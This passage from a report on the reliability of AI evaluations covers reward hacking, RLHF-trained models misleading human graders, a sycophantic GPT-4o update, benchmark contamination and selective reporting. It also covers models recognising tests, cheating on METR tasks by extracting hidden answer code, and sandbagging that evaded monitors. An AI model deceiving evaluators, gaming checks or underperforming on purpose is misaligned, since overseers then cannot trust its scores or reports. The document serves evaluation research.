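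A penalty on distance from the original model can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes huge errors. Suppose the original model gives a certain worthless answer one time in a million, and the reward model scores that answer 1,000 standard deviations above average. Training the model to give it 1% of the time raises the average proxy score by 10 standard deviations, but the distance is only 0.08 nats, less than for best-of-2. If the scores followed a bell curve, the same rise would take at least 50 nats. Training with the penalty would therefore favour the worthless answer, because it raises the score with by far the smallest move away from the original model.

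*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analysed the case where the proxy score's errors can be huge. That case requires a score without an upper limit, so it does not apply to a judge that passes or fails answers or rates them from 1 to 10. If the errors are small, or if they follow a bell curve and are independent of quality, the true score should in theory keep rising with the proxy score. The true score did not keep rising in the experiments, so the reward models' errors must have been of another kind.

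Maier and colleagues object that nobody knows what form the errors take, and they cite formal results in which the true value can fall without limit as the proxy rises. The successful prediction at n = 60,000 suggests that measurement can sometimes make up for not knowing the form of the errors. But the true score was readily available in that set-up, and the prediction covered only one way of optimising.

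### When people are the weak evaluators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that imitates human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes people worse at marking the model's answers. They used two tasks for which the correct marks were known. In one, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which was correct only if it passed every unit test. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

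Both models had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version on judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, a pilot study showed that people typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python marked answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the model had been through RLHF. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

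The models barely improved at either task, but people approved of more of their answers. The table gives the evaluators' q on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the change.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | q before | q after | Wrong marks before | Wrong marks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 0.59 | 0.35 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
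| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 0.53 | 0.30 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 0.70 | 0.52 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. They had not become careless; the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one example, a program from the trained model passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluators' tests but passed 58.3% of the full set.

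Training on the correct marks instead made the models more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than training in general. The time limits also matter, though many human evaluations are at least as hurried. Wen and colleagues did not test how more capable evaluators would do.

The evaluators had not supplied the reward during training, but they were still misled because their weaknesses resembled those of the reward. A held-back evaluator therefore needs to be better than the judge at the task, as well as absent from training.

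The same problem contributed to a failed update of ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

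Before the release, the new model did well on the usual test sets. In an A/B test, where a small share of users gets the new model, users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive user results and finished the release on 25 April. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

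The A/B test could not have caught the problem, because it measured users' immediate approval, which is much the same thing the new reward measured. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The expert testers were better evaluators than the A/B test. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will let doubts like theirs block a release even when A/B tests look good. It gave no figures for sycophancy before and after the update, so the case cannot show how much optimisation it took to cause the problem.

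### Training against a model judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The only reward came from an untrained language-model judge, which saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. At the start, Wang set each judge's pass mark so that the judge passed 80% of correct answers. The table shows five of the judges used for the smaller model. Wang measured accuracy and the share passed on 200 new problems, and q on answers during training.

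| Judge | q at start | q late in training | Share passed | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.01 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.74 | 0.14 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.53 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.24 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.11 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

The drop in q in the invented example, from 0.40 to 0.10, is therefore not extreme. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judge caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller model gained too little from rewards for correct answers to support the same conclusion.

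The wrong answers that the judges passed were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake, which are hard to catch with a filter. In one, the model correctly worked out how many drawings each of three children had, then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The strongest Qwen judge passed it.

Accuracy during training could have misled a tester. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, for instance from 23% to 47% for the smaller model with the 7B Qwen judge. But the model draws its training answers partly at random. In the four cases Wang checked, training had mostly made these answers more like the model's single most likely answer, without improving that answer. A tester should therefore compare versions on new problems, with the settings users will have.

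Within each family of judges, the larger one was harder to fool, but size was a poor predictor across families, as the last three rows show. It is unclear whether the gap between judge and model matters separately, because only one judge was smaller than the model it marked, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did. Wang cites an experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which the judge was weaker than the model, and weakening it further made the model exploit it sooner. Wang's own results come from small models, one task and two to four runs per pairing.

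A judge can come under optimisation pressure even when no model is being trained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the version with the best score. In one case, the instructions were for a judge that rated code, and the goal was to bring its ratings closer to human ones. The winning version deleted the whole marking scheme. The judge then returned no usable ratings, so the software recorded a default 3 out of 5 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. In another case, agents passed 100% of their tests by reading stored answer keys, while their real success rate was 68%.

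Wahi raises a warning whenever the pass rate rises on the cases used for tuning but not on cases held back. This check takes little work and catches instructions that fit only the tuning cases. If the same judge marks both sets, however, the check misses any error the judge makes on both, such as passing fluent wrong answers.

### Answers without content

Some judges give high marks to answers with no content. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* showed this for public tests that use model judges, and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed it for judges that compare an answer with a reference. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examined which of these flaws a model would learn to exploit.

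They tested 14 kinds of empty answer on seven judges. They then predicted that training would first exploit the kind with the highest exposure:

exposure = how often the model gives such an answer × how often the judge accepts it

The first factor, how often the model produces a flaw, matters because training can reinforce only what the model already does. The flaw with the highest exposure was the first to be exploited in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first flaw in only six. In one set-up, the judge accepted one kind of empty answer 61% of the time and another 90% of the time, but training exploited the less accepted kind because the model gave it several times as often.

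The model naturally gave empty answers in only 19 of 174,760 samples, and without help it did not exploit any flaw within 300 training steps. The researchers had to plant empty answers in its earlier training to study the effect. These results do not show that small models usually find such flaws by themselves, although Lyu and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which a model did learn to give empty answers. Best-of-n is also unlikely to reveal flaws this rare, because a tester using n = 16 would see an empty answer on roughly one prompt in 600.

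Exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem. On a hard problem, an empty answer may be the only one the judge accepts, so it gets a large advantage. A tester who tries a judge only on easy questions could miss the exploitation.

High accuracy on normal answers did not prevent exploitation either. One judge graded 97.9% of normal answers correctly and another 93.3%, but in training on hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

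Repairs have had mixed results. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of empty answer by rule in four runs, training exploited another kind each time. Hardening the judge itself seems to work better, although a judge that rejects every empty answer can still accept a fluent wrong one. Wang cites *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), in which hardening a judge against short deceptive strings eliminated sudden jumps in wrongly accepted answers during training. One of the seven judges in the study of empty answers, xVerify, accepted each of them on at most 0.4% of problems, and no run exploited it.

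*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) addresses fluent failures by automatically rewriting a judge's marking scheme to fit the true outcomes of agents' tasks. On new tasks, the share of failures that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. The paper describes this as a reduction of roughly half, but it is a third, a difference of three cases. The agent was not trained against the new scheme, so the improvement might not survive if it were.

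### Delaying the point where the curves part

Developers can reply that they need not optimise until a score breaks. They can stop early, use several judges, or replace the judge as the model changes. Each can help, but the evidence is uneven.

Early stopping has the best support. In the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, true scores rose well before they fell, so stopping near the peak keeps most of the benefit. But the judge's score doesn't show where the peak is, because it keeps rising. To find the peak, the developer needs scores from a better evaluator at several steps, or curves from a very similar set-up. Early stopping also cannot help when optimisation never improves the true score. For most pairings in Wang's experiment, stopping at the best moment gained less than four points of accuracy, and that gain could be partly luck, since each figure is the best of 20 or more measurements.

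Using several judges can help because an answer tuned to fool one may not fool another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), which Wang cites, proposed this remedy for reward models. Wang also had a Llama judge mark wrong answers from models trained against Qwen judges. Answers tuned against the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, while those tuned against the two larger ones fooled it to some extent. A judge from another model family is therefore useful for checking a trained model.

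Using several judges may be less useful as part of the reward, because training favours answers that they all wrongly pass, and judges often share mistakes. Even a stronger judge kept out of the training may not catch these answers. Wang cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models trained against reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning before giving a mark, also scored well with a "gold" judge, partly by writing adversarial answers. Some of the marks at each step should therefore come from experts or from a check of the outcome.

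Refreshing the judge means collecting new labels on the current model's answers and training a new judge on them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit by assuming that k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d and that α and β never change. The true score then becomes

true score = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

This adds β × d × log k to the true score. The peak is k times as high and occurs at a d that is k times as large. With four rounds, a developer could go four times as far, measured by d, before the true score fell. The score would still fall eventually, and the authors expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short. The result also comes from a calculation rather than an experiment.

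According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, a judge and a model that repeatedly adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This is most likely if the labels for each new judge come from the same hurried people or weak model as the old ones, because the new judge then learns the errors that the model has already learned to exploit.

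## Checking whether the developer selected or tuned for the test

A developer can also raise a model's score by testing several versions and publishing only the best result, letting test questions into the training data, tuning the model's style to the people who grade its answers, or choosing test conditions that favor it. None of these requires training the model against the judge, or the model cheating during the test. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell whether the developer did any of these things.

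### The best of ten equal versions

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, and each gives safe answers to exactly 90% of prompts. The developer tests every version on its own random set of 1,000 prompts, and experts mark all the answers correctly. Each score has a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000), or about 1 point, so the ten scores differ by chance. The developer publishes the highest. If the chance errors follow a bell curve, then on average

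expected best score = true score + c × standard error

where c is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Versions tested (n) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The published score is therefore about 1.5 points too high, although the experts made no mistakes and no version is better than another. Most of the inflation comes from the first few versions. Using four times as many prompts would halve the inflation. It is also smaller if all the versions answer the same prompts, because an unusually easy set then raises all ten scores together.

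If the versions differ in quality, the winner's lead is partly real and partly luck, as in regressional Goodhart. Testing the winner again on new prompts removes the part due to luck.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes into a public leaderboard with the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each AI model a strength π, such that

probability that model i beats model j = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

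The leaderboard reports these strengths on a scale like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The method assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of how each model performs.

Singh, Nan and colleagues argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that private testing breaks this assumption. They combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Some providers had tested several unreleased versions at once, and the leaderboard did not require them to publish every result. In a sample of comparisons from early 2025, the researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories, 10 from Google, and 27 from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

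It is less clear how much this helped. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. The two figures cannot both be right for the same simulation, since testing more versions should give a larger gain. Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, objects in its reply that the researchers arbitrarily chose the simulated spread of scores, which determines the size of the gain.

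The researchers also submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly answers that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer can still benefit from noise by publishing only the better score. If the intervals, of roughly ±21 points, are 95% intervals, publishing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

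Arena estimates that selection inflates a score by about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible because, with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. An 11-point lead means winning only 51.6% of comparisons, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close together.

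Arena adds that the inflation fades as new users vote on the released model. Another 3,000 votes would halve it. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response skipped his main concern, that vendors could submit dozens of models and hide all but the best score. New votes correct the released model's score but don't reveal how the other versions did.

The two sides also dispute whether access was fair. Several employees of Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, co-wrote the paper, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena says that any provider may test privately if there is capacity, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. For deciding whether to trust a score, fair access matters less than how many versions the developer tried and whether the best-scoring one was tested again.

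### A version that users did not get

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417. The announcement, which Willison reproduces, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers then noticed that this was not the model Meta had released, and Meta replied somewhat evasively that it experimented with different versions.

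Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, and that the standard version ranked 32nd. It also reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

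This score misled people because it came from an experimental version of the model, which was different from the one they could download. More votes would not have corrected it, because the experimental version may well have pleased voters as much as the score implied. Even for that version, the score measured what voters liked, which is not necessarily what is accurate or safe.

Arena has since tightened its rules. A provider must now confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ (Arena, 2026). Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, providers can still test several versions privately, but Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

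### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means a model's training data contained test questions or their answers. Some of the clearest evidence of contamination comes from programming tests, which measure capability rather than trustworthiness. One such test, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from public software projects. The model receives a bug report and the code, and its fix must pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

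OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). Some tests required details that were not in the bug report. In one case, correct fixes failed if they did not contain a function called "get_annotation".

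Models that remember the original fix can still pass such tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while solving one of them it recalled when the software had introduced the unstated feature. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the test, so differences in what models remember could account for a gain as large as the previous six months' rise in the best published score, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

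To look for memorised answers more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and up to 15 turns to get another model to reproduce them. A judge rated how much the other model revealed, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced specific details of some problems or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem's description and exact fix when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI does not report how many problems each model had memorised, so the audit cannot show how much of any score came from memorisation. The code and its fixes were public, so the models may have learned them without anyone deliberately training on the test.

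OpenAI stopped reporting the test in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By July it had audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken and has retracted its recommendation.

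If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed broken ones that make up at least 10% of the test. Some of those passes probably came from tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The July audit looked for broken tasks and did not examine contamination. OpenAI's February check had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but it was rarer and milder.

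A model can also benefit from training on questions that merely resemble the test. Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data, containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena conversations. They compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts kept out of the training. As the share of Arena data rose, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Accuracy on MMLU did not improve, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

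The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned patterns specific to one test instead of becoming better in general. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts graded by a language model, so the result is weak evidence about votes on the live leaderboard. Another possible explanation is that training on conversations may make a model better at conversations without improving its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry. Testing the model on conversations from another source would help to distinguish overfitting from a real improvement in conversation.

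### Choosing the test conditions

A model's score on a programming test also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets the model open files and run commands. Reiter (2025) describes a thread by Alejandro Cuadron, who ran o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. Reiter concludes that OpenAI had adjusted the set-up in a way that might be defensible but made comparison with other models meaningless. This is a second-hand account of one person's run, so it is weaker evidence than the audits.

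Safety tests give developers even more choice. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single broad safety protocol that developers applied consistently to the leading models. Developers use different judges, consider different attacks and allow attackers different numbers of attempts. If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker allowed 20 attempts succeeds 64% of the time. A developer could accurately publish whichever figure it preferred.

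### From capability tests to safety tests

The same methods would work on a safety or truthfulness benchmark, though none of these cases shows that a developer tuned a model for one. TruthfulQA's questions are public, like the SWE-bench problems, so a model could learn the expected answers without becoming more truthful elsewhere.

Flawed capability tests can also affect safety decisions directly. OpenAI uses capability tests to judge whether a model has become dangerously capable. A lower score suggests a safer model, so a test that rejects correct solutions makes the model look safer than it is. A developer seeking approval for a release would have a reason to select the lowest score instead of the highest.

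### Checks an outsider can make

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts it hasn't seen in training. Its training data included 30% of the prompts in a public test, and it refuses all of those. It scores 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 90 = 93% on the public test, but about 90% on prompts the tester has never published. The gap suggests contamination, provided the two sets are equally hard. The best way to ensure that is to write one pool of prompts and split it at random before publishing half.

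The main drawback of a held-back set is the number of prompts it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between scores of 93% and 90%, the tester needs about 1,350 prompts in each set, and OpenAI describes having experts write private tasks as resource-intensive. A held-back set also becomes less reliable with use. A developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every prompt the tester sends. If the tester reports a score for each of ten versions, the developer can also pick the version that scores best on the held-back set.

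Rewriting public items takes less work than writing new ones. The tester changes the names, numbers or wording while keeping the difficulty the same, and a large drop in the score suggests that the model had memorised the originals. Someone must check every rewritten item, because a careless change can make a question harder. The tester can also give both sets to an older model, trained before the test existed. If its score drops too, the rewritten items may be harder. Rewriting may miss contamination if the developer trained the model on paraphrases.

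A third party can test every model with the same set-up, using the version that users get. This would have caught the Llama 4 mismatch. But the third party has to pay for the computing and engineering, and its own set-up can affect the scores. Epoch AI uses only the 484 problems that work on its systems, and it substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so its earlier and later scores may not be comparable (*SWE-bench Verified*). Independent testing also doesn't prevent contamination if the problems are public.

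Questions written after a model's release cannot have been in its training data, unless they repeat older ones. On Chatbot Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Someone must keep writing new questions and run older models on them to keep comparisons fair. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the final ranking, because its old results no longer reflected the current tasks. A new date on a score is not enough, since Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that teams could rerun the old test to make a result look fresh.

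### What the developer has to disclose

Outsiders cannot count the versions a developer tested in private, but if the developer discloses every version and score, a reader can estimate the effect of selection from the table above. Subtracting the full 1.54 standard errors for ten versions would correct too much if some versions really were better than others, so a new test of the winner is better. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish all results permanently and limit each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time, which would reduce c to 0.85.

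Disclosure takes little effort, but it reveals unsuccessful work to competitors. It also depends on honesty, because a developer can run any public test on its own computers and tell nobody. For a safety claim, the tester can avoid this dependence by choosing new prompts after the developer has fixed the final version, and using the expert labels for the answers to those prompts. The estimate then can't be inflated by selecting a version that scored well by luck, however many versions the developer tried.

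## Checking whether the model acts differently when tested

With new prompts and good expert labels, a tester can learn how a model behaves in a test, but users want to know how it will behave with them. Every evaluation relies on the assumption that behavior in the test predicts behavior in use, just as a driving examiner assumes that a learner who stops at red lights during the test will stop at them afterwards.

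A capable model's test results can be misleading even if its developer never tuned it for the test. The model may recognise the test and behave better than usual, or behave worse because the consequences seem unreal. It may find the answer key or exploit the marking in some other way. It may also underperform on purpose, which makes it look harmless on a test of dangerous abilities.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

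Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean either that a model can tell it is being tested or that it says so, neither of which shows that it acts differently.

Suppose a model gives safe answers 95% of the time when it takes a conversation for a test and 80% of the time when it doesn't. It recognises 80% of tests, but it also mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. Its true scores are

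in the test: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 92%

in use: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 83%

If the test prompts are otherwise like the ones people use, the difference is

gap = (share of tests recognised − share of real conversations mistaken for tests) × change in behaviour

which here is 0.60 × 15, or 9 points. Expert labels cannot reveal this gap, because the experts mark the test answers correctly.

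The gap is zero if either factor is zero, so a model that detects every test but never changes its behaviour doesn't distort the evaluation. The model's statements about being tested aren't part of the formula and are only a clue to the first factor, detection.

Recognising a test, mentioning it and behaving differently because of it therefore each need separate evidence. To measure recognition, testers ask models to sort transcripts or look for a signal in the models' internal activity. To count mentions, they read the reasoning that many models write before answering. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, they need an experiment that changes whether the model thinks it is being tested but keeps the task the same. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify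 which kind of awareness they measured.

### How well models recognise tests

In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones were tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which use tools over many steps. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

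In *EvalDetectBench*, also the source of these figures, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts. They asked 12 models up to five closed questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a test suite or from production, and used the share of "test" answers as the score. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. The invented model above, with its rates of 80% and 20%, would have an AUROC of about 0.88 if its ratings followed bell curves, so its ability to recognize tests is realistic.

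Such measurements have biases. Needham and colleagues had picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1, and Li and colleagues found that this fixed set understated other models' AUROC by up to 0.08. Every judge also rated conversations with Claude models as more lifelike than those with GPT or Gemini models, and which model was in the conversation explained 11% of the variation in ratings. A model could therefore seem good at spotting tests merely because many of the real conversations it judged were with Claude.

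Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This holds only if the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model also doesn't show whether it recognised the test while taking it.

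Researchers can use a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, instead of asking the model whether it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that this internal signal grew steadily with model size across 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters. These results show that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models use it.

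### How often models mention the test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of some runs. Li and colleagues cite this result and add that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported that the rate had risen from about 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by an Apollo researcher, gives the same final figure. But the summary of the talk attributes the starting figure, 1–2%, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another company's model, so the size of the rise is less certain than the final rate. The models also reasoned about what the grader wanted and searched for grading scripts.

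Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, also show high rates. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model's rate as significantly higher than in earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo in which Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the high setting. When OpenAI had Astra redo real coding tasks, the rate was only 9.6%. The rate depends on the test as well as the model, so comparing rates from different tests shows little.

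How often a model mentions being tested is a lower bound on how often it recognizes a test. According to Li and colleagues, models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found rates near zero in most of the open models it tested. A tester who reads only the reasoning would judge such models unaware, whether or not they are.

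### When the model exploits the marking

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and could not settle on a score because the model cheated so often. METR scores a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

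METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate depends on how it counts the runs in which the model cheated.

| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
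|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well on these tasks as its other runs suggest |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | A model that cheats could also have done the task honestly |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The choice of rule would matter less for an ordinary pass rate. If 100 runs contain 50 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 20 cases of cheating, the three rules give 50%, 62.5% and 70%, and the difference can never exceed the share of cheating runs. A time horizon has no such limit because it is the task length at which success falls to 50%, and if the model still succeeds more than half the time on day-long tasks, that length is beyond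 the longest task in the test. Dropping the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of its informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row.

On its own, the 11.3-hour figure would place GPT-5.6 Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the 270-hour figure would suggest it could do nearly seven weeks of work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its rivals mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

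A tester in this position should publish the score under each rule, together with the rate of cheating. It is better still to close the loophole and run those tasks again, because the tester then measures whether the model can solve them without cheating instead of assuming an answer. This corrects only the cheating that the tester has noticed. Anthropic reran some of Claude Opus 4.6's problems on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, after improved checks flagged 11 answers that the model had reached by unintended means. With the leaks removed, the model still got eight of the 11 right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered the score more than three times as much.

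METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A low rate of cheating under one wording may therefore not hold under another.

### Deliberate underperformance

Cheating makes a model look more able than it is, while sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes it look less able. Sandbagging matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score helps a model get approved for release.

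A low score is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a high score. A model that solves a hard problem without cheating has shown that it can, but one that fails may be unable to solve the problem or may not have tried. Expert labels can't be used to distinguish these two kinds of failure, because the answer is wrong in both.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model did so, and even monitors designed to catch sandbagging did not detect it. This shows that Astra can hide underperformance when told to underperform, but it is not evidence that Astra underperforms unprompted. OpenAI also says that a monitor that sees only a model's actions would struggle to tell deliberate failure from inability.

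A tester can check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, by looking for inconsistent results, such as failures on easy items alongside successes on harder ones, or a score far below what would be expected from other benchmarks. Such results are worth investigating, but poor instructions or a software fault could also produce them. If the tester cannot rule out sandbagging, they should claim only that the model did not show the ability under the test conditions, because a low score is not enough to establish that the model lacks it.

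### More realistic tests

A tester can try to reduce the first factor in the gap by making tests harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. If that holds, a request that a real employer might make should disguise a test better than a detailed imitation of an office.

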